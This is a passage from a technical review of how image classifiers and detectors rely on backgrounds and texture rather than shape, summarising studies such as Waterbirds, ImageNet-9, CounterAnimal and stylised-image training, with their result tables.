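The photographs also often show several objects. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the networks had to classify whole cluttered scenes instead of the labelled object. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji also found that classifying the objects in isolation removed a large part of the drop. Isolating an object removes both the background, which could mislead the network, and other things that the network might correctly name, so the improvement has at least two possible explanations.

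### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers can edit pictures to change the background without changing the object. To make the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of oceans, lakes and forests (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the number of images for each combination of bird type and background.

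| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group it does worst on, out of the four. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average stayed high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so a network could get every one of them wrong and still score almost 99%. The test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, so that there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

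A forest is strong evidence for "landbird" because there are 62 landbirds for every waterbird on land, while there are only about 6 waterbirds for every landbird on water. This imbalance comes partly from the backgrounds and partly from landbirds being more than three times as common overall. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore result from a class being rare as well as from reliance on the background.

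The network also labelled all 240 exceptions in the training set correctly (56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water), but evidently by memorising many details specific to those pictures. Sagawa and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. This works poorly once the network has memorised the training set, because no group then has a high loss. When the team stopped training early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%, with an average accuracy of 93.2%. The method requires someone to record the background of every training picture.

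### ImageNet objects on other backgrounds

Waterbirds was built to have a strong link between class and background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers use the links that already exist in ImageNet. They grouped some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training and 450 test images per class.

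The team used a standard segmentation tool, GrabCut, to cut out the objects. They made several altered versions of each test image:

- **Background only:** A strip of background, repeated across the whole image, replaces the object.
- **Foreground only:** The object stays, and the rest of the image is black.
- **Same class:** The object has a background from another image of its own class, such as a dog in front of another dog's lawn.
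- **Random class:** The object has a background from an image of a randomly chosen class.
- **Next class:** The object has a background from the next class on the list, so every background is misleading.

For the background-only images, the team avoided software that fills gaps with plausible invented content, because it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

Reliance on the background is accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus accuracy with random-class backgrounds. Comparing with the original photographs would be less fair, because cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of its old surroundings. Both altered versions have these flaws, so their effects mostly cancel out.

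The table compares four ResNet-50s. The first was trained on ImageNet-9, the second on a set about four times as large with the same nine classes, the third on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the fourth on ImageNet-9 objects placed on backgrounds from random classes.

| Test images | ImageNet-9 | Larger set | Full ImageNet | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 73.2% |
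| Background only | 40.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Foreground only | 63.2% | 84.1% | not given | 74.9% |
| Same class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% | 71.3% |
| Random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 71.5% |
| Next class | 48.8% | 71.2% | not given | 71.1% |
| Same minus random | 20.2 points | 14.3 points | 6.0 points | −0.2 points |

A network trained on the nine classes of ImageNet-9 can recognise many images from the background alone, well above the 11% expected from guessing. Networks trained only on backgrounds did slightly better, at about 40 to 50%. The background also affected the answer when the object was in full view. When the background no longer matched the object, the ImageNet-9 network's accuracy fell by 20 points, while that of the network trained on all of ImageNet fell by only 6.

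Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the ImageNet network relied so much less on background. Having to tell 1,000 classes apart may be a small part of the reason, since two breeds of dog can stand on the same lawn, where the background won't distinguish them. When the team trained networks on the same images with 144 class labels instead of 9, the gap shrank by only 2.3 points. In another test, adding more images of the same classes made little difference.

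The study also has some evidence on shape. The network trained on the larger set scored 55.8% when a black cut-out replaced the object, leaving its outline visible, and 34.0% when a black rectangle covered the object. The ImageNet-9 network scored 42.2% and 32.9%. More training data may therefore help a network use outlines, though the rectangle also hides more of the background.

### Misleading backgrounds

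For 87.5% of the objects in the study, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. Both figures are worst cases. An object counts toward the 87.5% if just one of the test set's 3,600 backgrounds from other classes has this effect.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the ImageNet-9 network needed the background for 35% of the images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was placed on a background from a random class. This overstates how often the network needed the original background, because it may also have failed because the new background misled it or the editing damaged the image. Even when the new background came from the same class, the network scored 12 points lower than on the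 originals.

More accurate networks relied less on background. Among five networks that learned from the larger set, the least accurate had a gap of 22.0 points and the most accurate a gap of 13.0. The most accurate network was also better at classifying backgrounds alone (45.7%, against 41.5% for the least accurate), so its gap was presumably smaller because it had improved even more at recognising the object. The trend was similar but less regular among networks trained on all of ImageNet, where ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the five in the study's main comparison but was not the most accurate.

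### CLIP and animals in unusual places

The networks in these studies learned from labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the description that fits best. It did well on many of the usual robustness tests. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that these tests overstated CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed them around the misleading cues that ImageNet networks learn.

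Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal from unedited photographs on the nature website iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it covers 45 kinds of animal and divides the pictures of each into common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models were noticeably less accurate in the uncommon surroundings. The drop was smaller for networks trained on ImageNet, although larger CLIP models and better training data helped.

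This does not show that ImageNet networks rely less on background in general. CounterAnimal captures cues that CLIP models tend to learn, so it may favor ImageNet networks for the same reason that older tests favored CLIP. By contrast, *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. Its test used misleading cues that CLIP had picked up for ImageNet classes, along with 50 cues known from earlier work on ImageNet.

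CounterAnimal's two groups also differ in more than their backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) replaced the background with grey and cropped the pictures to the animal. For two large CLIP models, the gaps between the groups, about 10% and 6%, hardly changed. The animals may look different in the two groups. Ptarmigans, for instance, are white in winter and brown in summer, so a photograph on grass may show different plumage from one on snow.

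*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a CLIP model on Waterbirds, a dataset of edited images that the model had not trained on. It recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP had thus learned some associations between birds and backgrounds from captioned web images.

Roder and Schweighofer tested newer models on Waterbirds in 2026, again without training them on it. Qwen3-VL, a multimodal model that answers written questions about images, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% and an overall accuracy of 86.5% when told to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction. The version of CLIP they tested reached only 31.5% and 60.0%. An overall accuracy of 60% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so CLIP probably had trouble with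 the categories "waterbird" and "landbird" as well as with the backgrounds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was much higher on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, between 79.6% and 92.4% depending on the test.

### Object detectors in unfamiliar scenes

Unlike a classifier, which has to give an answer, an object detector can miss the object entirely. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, from the older Faster R-CNN to recent transformers, on photographs from MS COCO. In one experiment, they replaced the background in 1,079 photographs that each had a single labelled object, using scenes that contained no detectable objects.

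They measured how well an object (o) suits a scene (s) with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂(P(o, s) / (P(o) × P(s))) / −log₂ P(o, s)

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(s) the share that show the scene, and P(o, s) the share with both. Suppose an object appears in 10% of photographs, a scene in 1%, and the two together in 0.5%. By chance they would appear together in 0.1%, so NPMI is positive, about 0.30. A score of 0 means that they appear together as often as they would by chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

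On the new backgrounds, the detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects than before. They also made 31% to 44% fewer predictions in total, and fewer false alarms. The drop in false alarms is less informative because the team had chosen backgrounds with nothing to detect. The detectors often failed to propose any rectangle that overlapped enough with the object, so in most cases the problem was not just lower confidence.

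The detectors did best when object and scene had little statistical connection. Compared with the original photographs, the share of objects for which a detector proposed a suitable rectangle fell by 22.5% in the least compatible scenes, 3.6% in the middle group and 9.9% in the most compatible. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned a narrow range of lighting, scale and position for objects in familiar scenes, and that pasted objects fall outside it.

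That explanation does not account for a similar pattern in unedited photographs, which contain no pasted objects. Compared with the middle group, average precision was 23 to 35% lower for the objects least compatible with their scenes and 6 to 14% lower for the most compatible. But the groups contain different objects, and some may be harder to detect. A fork in a kitchen, for example, is highly compatible with its scene but small and often partly hidden.

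### Automated background swapping

If certain objects usually appear against certain backgrounds in the training photographs, researchers can break that link before training. Xiao and colleagues did this with random backgrounds, and the background then had almost no effect on their network's predictions. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, does the same with little manual labelling.

For Waterbirds, people first mark the bird in 287 training photographs by selecting the squares of a 16 by 16 grid that contain it. A small network learns from these examples to predict the squares for all the other photographs. The software then cuts out every bird and uses an image-generation model to fill the hole, which gives a complete background. While the classifier trains, the software repeatedly picks a bird, resizes, shifts and rotates it, and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen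 class. The bird keeps its original label. The finished classifier takes ordinary photographs, so its users don't have to cut out objects.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. In the harder version, the researchers removed the exceptions from the training set, so every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land.

| Training method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
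| Ordinary | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Older background-editing method with exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92% | 92.2% |

Group DRO can only give more weight to pictures that exist, so it can't help when every training picture follows the usual pairing of object and background. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations. It also had the best or second-best result in most tests on the dog pictures, for which the team labelled 400 images.

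The labels must cover the whole object. The team tested this with labels computed from exact outlines of the birds. Accuracy fell sharply when the labels included only the squares that the bird filled completely, but hardly changed when they included every square it touched. The quality of the generated background mattered less. Replacing it with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points.

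Adding altered scenes to the training data can also help object detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 11,000 altered images, roughly 9% of its training set. Depending on the type of alteration, the retrained detector missed 9 to 21% fewer objects in ordinary photographs.

### When context is useful evidence

Context is often informative, though background swapping treats it as a distraction. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, and may need it when an object is blurred or distorted. Their network trained on random backgrounds scored 73.2% on original photographs, compared with 86.0% for the network trained with the usual backgrounds. Some of this loss may come from training on cut-out objects, but some probably comes from giving up useful evidence. The Waterbirds test cannot measure such a loss, because each kind of bird appears equally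 often on land and on water, so the background contains no information about the label.

One mistake a classifier can make with context is to give it too much weight. Among the Waterbirds training images with water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 5.7 to 1, so "waterbird" is the best guess for a bird too blurred to recognise. Suppose instead that the bird is in focus, and that its beak and feet are 50 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds, whatever the background. The odds are then 50 to 5.7, or almost 9 to 1, in favour of "landbird". A classifier that still answers "waterbird" is giving the background more weight than its training data justify.

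The other mistake is to keep relying on a link between background and label that no longer holds. A classifier may give the background the right weight for its training images and still fail in a place where waterbirds are as common in the forest as on the water. Whether it is acceptable to rely on the background therefore depends on where people will use the classifier. A biologist who never moves the camera traps can benefit from a classifier that has learned their backgrounds. If the biologist adds cameras in new places, the same classifier may make twice as many errors there.

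## 2020 to 2024: why training produces a preference for texture

In 2018 Geirhos's team attributed the preference for texture to the training photographs. Their experiment with repainted photographs showed that training data can change the preference, but it did not show what causes the preference in ordinary training. Researchers have since tested the usual cropping of training images, the training objective and the design of the network as possible causes. Changes to the training images had the largest effect on the preference. Theoretical work has explained why a network may follow an easy cue when a more reliable one is available.

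### Learning shape from scratch

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs rely on texture because shape is harder for them to learn. They trained new networks on images with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. One set consisted of Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of S's. Both cues are letters and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer images and less training for the large letters.

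The design of a CNN therefore does not force it to prefer texture. But shape could still be the harder cue in photographs, because a sheep's outline changes with its pose, while a large H has the same form in every image apart from some rotation.

### Random crops

ImageNet networks usually train on random rectangular crops, each covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area. The software resizes each crop to 224 by 224 pixels and picks a new one every time it uses the photograph, which makes the pictures harder to memorise. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, the smallest square crop is about 122 pixels wide. In a close-up of a sheep, a crop that small may show only wool from the flank and none of the animal's outline, but its label is still "sheep". Over many crops, wool therefore predicts the label more reliably than the outline does.

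Hermann and colleagues compared this procedure with training on the centre of each photograph.

| Network | Shape bias: random crops | Shape bias: centre crops | ImageNet top-1: random crops | ImageNet top-1: centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

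Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks, but each still preferred texture, so random cropping is only part of the cause. Centre crops also remove variety, because the network sees the same part of a photograph every time. To separate the two effects, the team kept the crops random but raised their minimum area from 8% of the photograph to as much as 64%. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and accuracy fell.

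### Blur, colour and noise

The team also altered a random half of the training images in other ways. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, including how often it classified images by shape or by texture when the two conflicted. The last four rows add one change at a time.

| Changes to training | Shape bias | Shape named | Texture named | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
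| Quarter and half turns | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| And crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| And changes to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| And three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

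The combination produced a network that preferred shape without any repainted photographs. Noise and blur probably help because they damage texture more than shape.

With noise alone, the network named the texture 9.6 points less often and the shape only 5.5 points more often. Much of the higher shape bias therefore came from getting worse at texture. With all the changes, it named the shape more than three times as often as before, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

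These are controlled experiments on one network, so they are good evidence that the changes caused the difference. They do not explain why a network trained on centre crops still prefers texture. That preference must come from the photographs, their labels or the network itself.

### Training objective and network design

ImageNet's labels are a plausible cause, because telling 120 breeds of dog apart may require attention to fur. To test this, Hermann and colleagues used self-supervised training, in which the network learns from a task that needs no human labels. In one such task, the network predicts whether a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The team then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on the ImageNet labels.

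The rotation task raised shape bias from 29.8% to 47.0% in AlexNet and from 21.9% to 32.3% in ResNet-50. ResNet-50's score rose because the model chose the texture label far less often (29.8%, down from 48.2%). It chose the shape label only slightly more often (14.2%, up from 13.5%). Many textures look much the same upside down, so they help little with this task.

Another method, SimCLR, trains a network to give similar outputs for differently altered copies of the same photograph. It gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37.0%, but ordinary training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%. The alterations therefore seem to matter more here than the training objective. None of these tests entirely removes the influence of the labels, because the final layers learned from them.

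Changes to the network's design had modest effects. A version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with attention over small neighbourhoods had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. This is weak evidence about vision transformers, whose attention spans the whole image. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%. Kayyam nevertheless attributes the preference for texture to the architecture of CNNs. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) describes a way to induce shape bias by changing the pooling step.

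### Shape information inside the network

A network that classifies an image by its texture may still have extracted its shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and ResNet-50, then trained linear classifiers on the values in a given layer to identify the shape or texture of images in which the two conflicted. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers identified 77.9% of shapes and 65.6% of textures. In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging step, they identified 66.2% of shapes and 80.9% of textures. Yet ResNet-50's own output matched the shape for only 15.7% of the images.

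Shape became harder to recover after ResNet-50's averaging step and in AlexNet's final layers. The networks therefore compute a lot of shape information that has little influence on their answers. Some or all of it may concern only local shape.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many units carry information about shape and how many about texture. They repainted PASCAL VOC photographs with five textures and compared each unit's outputs for pairs of images. A unit carries shape information if its outputs correlate across two repainted versions of the same photograph, and texture information if they correlate across different photographs with the same texture.

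| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 536 | 477 |
| Shape-ResNet | 376 | 640 |
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |

The method assigns some of the 2,048 units in each network's last stage to shape, some to texture, and the rest to neither. Shape-ResNet, whose training ended with ordinary photographs, is much closer to the ordinary network than its name suggests.

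The numbers are shares calculated from the correlations, not counts of individually identified units. BagNet-9 cannot relate parts of an image more than 9 pixels apart, yet the method assigns it 276 shape units. Much of what the method counts as shape must therefore be local edges that remain after repainting.

In ResNet-50, the share of units assigned to shape rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. This fits the finding that the network loses shape information mainly after its convolutional layers.

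Islam and colleagues also trained a small add-on network to mark an object's pixels using the frozen ResNet-50's last-stage values. Its score, the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover, was 79.8%, close to the 82.2% of a network trained entirely for this task. With an untrained ResNet-50, the score was 58.0%. Most of this ability appeared within the first 10 of 90 passes through the training data.

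However, locating an object's silhouette is different from recognising the object by it. On repainted photographs, the score fell to 45.7%, and to 8.5% when the add-on also had to name the object.

### The band of detail that networks use

Spatial frequency is the number of light-to-dark cycles across an image, so finer patterns have higher frequencies. The broad form of a sheep is mostly low frequency, and the curls of its wool are high frequency. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks used to recognise objects. The researchers added noise to greyscale photographs in one narrow band of frequencies at a time and found how much noise lowered accuracy to 50%.

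People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest, such as 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. A three-octave band could run from 14 to 112 cycles per image, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people can still disrupt a network.

Networks with narrower frequency bands had a stronger shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, and width, centre and sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51%. This does not show that a wide band causes a preference for texture, because the networks with the strongest shape bias were mainly vision transformers and scaled-up CNNs, whose design or size could explain both the narrow bands and the shape bias. Frequency also does not cleanly separate shape from texture, because a sharp outline contains high frequencies too.

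Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrower bands might make networks more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* (2026) tested a version of this idea by training networks to rely more on the human band. These networks became easier to fool with adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image designed to cause errors. The result concerns robustness and does not settle the link with shape bias, but it is a good reason not to assume the correlations are causal.

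### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats reliance on texture as an example of a more general problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source, but fails on images that differ from them systematically. If a rule works only on the training images, the problem is overfitting.

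The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned the positions. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape would also have worked on the training images, as would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The training data therefore didn't indicate which of the three rules the researchers wanted.

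By this definition, whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. It is one if people want the network to recognise a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but not if the task is to identify fabrics. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) explicitly defines a shortcut relative to another feature. The shortcut must be easy to learn, and the model must wrongly rely on it more than on the other feature when the two conflict.

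According to Geirhos and colleagues, how easily a network learns a cue depends on the network's design, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used the positions of the stars and moons. The usual loss also does little to make a network learn a second cue. Once the network gives "sheep" a probability of 0.98 from the wool alone, the gradient on the "sheep" score for that photograph is only 2% of its maximum size, so the network learns little from the outline.

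### Predictivity and availability

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) showed that a network can prefer an easy cue to a more reliable one. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. A simple weighted sum was enough to extract the easy cue. The hard cue required combining several digits, as with a lamp that is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, so that neither switch alone is informative. When the hard cue matched the label 90% of the time and the easy cue only 80%, a five-layer network still preferred the easy cue.

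Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They varied both in artificial data, for instance by multiplying one cue's values by a constant to make it more available. When the values of a cue that was 85% predictive were 64 times as large as those of a cue that was 90% predictive, networks relied on the less predictive cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

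In their theory, a simple two-layer network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a × μ, where a is the size of the cue's values and μ increases with predictivity. For predictivities of 90% and 85%, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. The network should therefore be more sensitive to the 85% cue once that cue's values are more than 1.24 times as large as those of the 90% cue. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact threshold should not be expected to hold for a real CNN.

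In images, size can make a cue more available. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped to predict the label. When the circle was four times as large, the network relied more on its colour, even if the square's colour was a more reliable predictor. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Making the bird larger or removing colour from the background improved accuracy on birds in mismatched surroundings.

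### A worked example with a shorn sheep

A classifier can even prefer an easy cue to one that is always right. Suppose a linear classifier learns to tell sheep from goats from ten photographs, with positive scores for sheep and negative scores for goats. A woolly coat has the value 10 and a smooth coat −10. The outline is harder to extract, so its value is only 1 for a sheep and −1 for a goat, but it is right in all ten photographs. The coat is right in every photograph except one, which shows a shorn sheep in front of a red barn. The barn has the value 10 and appears in no other photograph.

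When a linear classifier can get every training example right, long training by gradient descent leads to a particular solution. Its weights are proportional to the smallest ones that give every photograph a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here "smallest" refers to the sum of the squared weights. Two candidates are:

- **Outline only:** A weight of 1 is enough for all ten photographs. The sum of squares is 1.
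- **Coat and barn:** A weight of 0.1 on the coat gives the nine ordinary photographs a score of 1. The shorn sheep gets −1 from its coat, so the barn must add 2, which takes a weight of 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The best solution relies almost entirely on the coat and the barn, with a weight of about 0.05 on the outline. It can use the coat, the easy cue, because the barn lets it memorise the one exception, the shorn sheep. It labels all ten photographs correctly but would mistake the next shorn sheep for a goat unless there were a barn behind it. Without the barn in the training photograph, the classifier could label the shorn sheep correctly only by using the outline, and the best solution would ignore the coat.

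Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ran a larger version with 1,000 training examples. One cue was always right. A second, easier cue had values ten times as large but was right only 90% of the time. Each example also included 298 numbers of random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training by using the noise to memorise the exceptions to the easier cue. On test data in which that cue was right only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

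This seems to conflict with the theory of Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in which linear networks have no bias towards available cues. The likely explanation is that their artificial data contained only the two cues, so a linear network had no noise to memorise.

Puli and colleagues reduced the use of shortcuts in several image and language tasks with losses that discourage scores from growing beyond a certain point. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that these losses cannot fully solve the problem. In its analysis of linear networks, cues shared by large groups of training examples are learned faster and keep more influence after training, even when the loss limits the scores. Lim, Kim and Moon also found that shortcuts in real images were less predictive than the intended cues but more available.

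### Is texture the easier cue?

Texture could be easy for networks to pick up in photographs because it covers much of an object and survives cropping. But Hermann and Lampinen found that AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned mainly shape from artificial images of coloured, textured shapes when shape and texture both predicted the label perfectly. Shape was also easier to recover from the networks before training. Together with the results on Navon figures, this suggests that texture is not always easier for CNNs to learn.

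The advantage of texture probably depends on the images and on how the software prepares them. Small crops make the outline a less reliable cue, while noise and blur make fine texture less reliable. This fits the changes in shape bias that Hermann and colleagues measured. To test this explanation on ImageNet, researchers would need to know how well shape and texture each predict its labels, and these studies could control that only in artificial data. Burgert and colleagues dispute that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

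## 2020 to 2026: whether more use of shape improves generalisation

Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a stronger shape bias makes networks more accurate and robust. Others took up the idea, and *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) raised the question of whether texture bias might be a common cause of several kinds of failure. Later experiments mostly provide evidence against the 2018 conclusion. Researchers have trained networks that classify by shape far more often without becoming more accurate on damaged images. They have also made networks much more accurate on such images even though the networks still relied more on texture than on shape.

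The answer also depends on the test images, which fall into four groups:

- **Familiar images** come from the same source as the training photographs.
- **Corruptions** are photographs damaged by noise, blur, fog or compression, as in ImageNet-C.
- **New styles** are sketches, paintings, cartoons and toys of the same objects.
- **Adversarial noise** is a set of tiny pixel changes that an attacker calculates from the network's own gradients to cause an error.

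### Edge maps and stylised photographs

Training on stylised photographs makes a network favour shape, but also exposes it to far more varied images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects with a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. They used an edge-detection network to turn each photograph into a black-and-white edge map, which keeps the contours and discards the texture. They also repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings, and blended photographs with these stylised edge maps in equal parts.

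Most networks trained first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of altered images and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on familiar images, so differences in general accuracy cannot explain the results. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 images whose shape and texture conflict, the shape bias calculated from those answers, and the average accuracy across 15 kinds of image corruption.

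| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Photographs overlaid with stylised edges | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

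Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of times a network named the shape, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images by almost 3 points. Repainting the edge maps raised that accuracy by about 10 points. The most robust network, trained on the overlaid photographs, named the shape only 22 times.

Mummadi and colleagues compared the networks mainly by their number of shape answers. The shape bias score ranks them differently, because the network trained on stylised photographs gave so few texture answers. But the score does not predict robustness either, since the network trained on edge maps had a higher shape bias than the one trained on overlaid photographs and was much less accurate on corrupted images.

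The team concluded that stylisation works as data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of an image that keep its label. A network that has seen sheep with many different colours and surfaces has to learn features that still identify sheep when these change, and some of those features also work on images with noise or frost. Taking styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. The copies seem to need some resemblance to real photographs, because robustness fell when the stylised edges dominated the overlay. It also fell when the photograph dominated, which left little variety.

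With 200 classes, greater use of shape again did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. Training on stylised photographs gave 273 shape answers out of 880 and 52.4% accuracy on corrupted images. Adding pretraining on edge maps raised the shape answers to 337 but lowered the accuracy to 47.7%. ResNet-50 and two other CNN designs behaved similarly.

In another experiment, the team kept all of an ordinary network's filters fixed and retrained only the values that rescale and shift their outputs. Retraining these values on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%, so the network must already have had features that survive blur but made little use of them. Retraining them on stylised photographs instead doubled how often the network answered by shape, which fits the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks compute shape information they hardly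 use.

The comparison is not perfectly even, because stylised photographs counted in full in the second stage of training, while edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as photographs. A larger weight for edge maps reduced accuracy on familiar images. The experiments therefore show that favouring shape is not enough to make a network robust to corruption, but they do not rule out a small benefit.

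### The same images with different labels

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, used style transfer between pairs of ImageNet photographs, which gave images such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They then trained networks on ordinary photographs together with these conflicting images, labelled in one of three ways: by shape, by texture or by both. The label for both cues is a weighted mixture:

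y = γ y_shape + (1 − γ) y_texture

With γ set to 0.8, the example is labelled 0.8 chimpanzee and 0.2 lemon. The loss is lowest when the network gives the two labels those probabilities, so the network has to use both cues to minimise it.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) later tested the resulting ResNet-50s under identical conditions. The last column gives accuracy under a weak adversarial attack that adjusts the pixels in 40 small steps.

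| Label on conflicting images | Shape bias | Familiar images | Corruptions | Sketches | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such images | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 27.9% | 25.2% |
| Both | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 28.4% | 26.0% |

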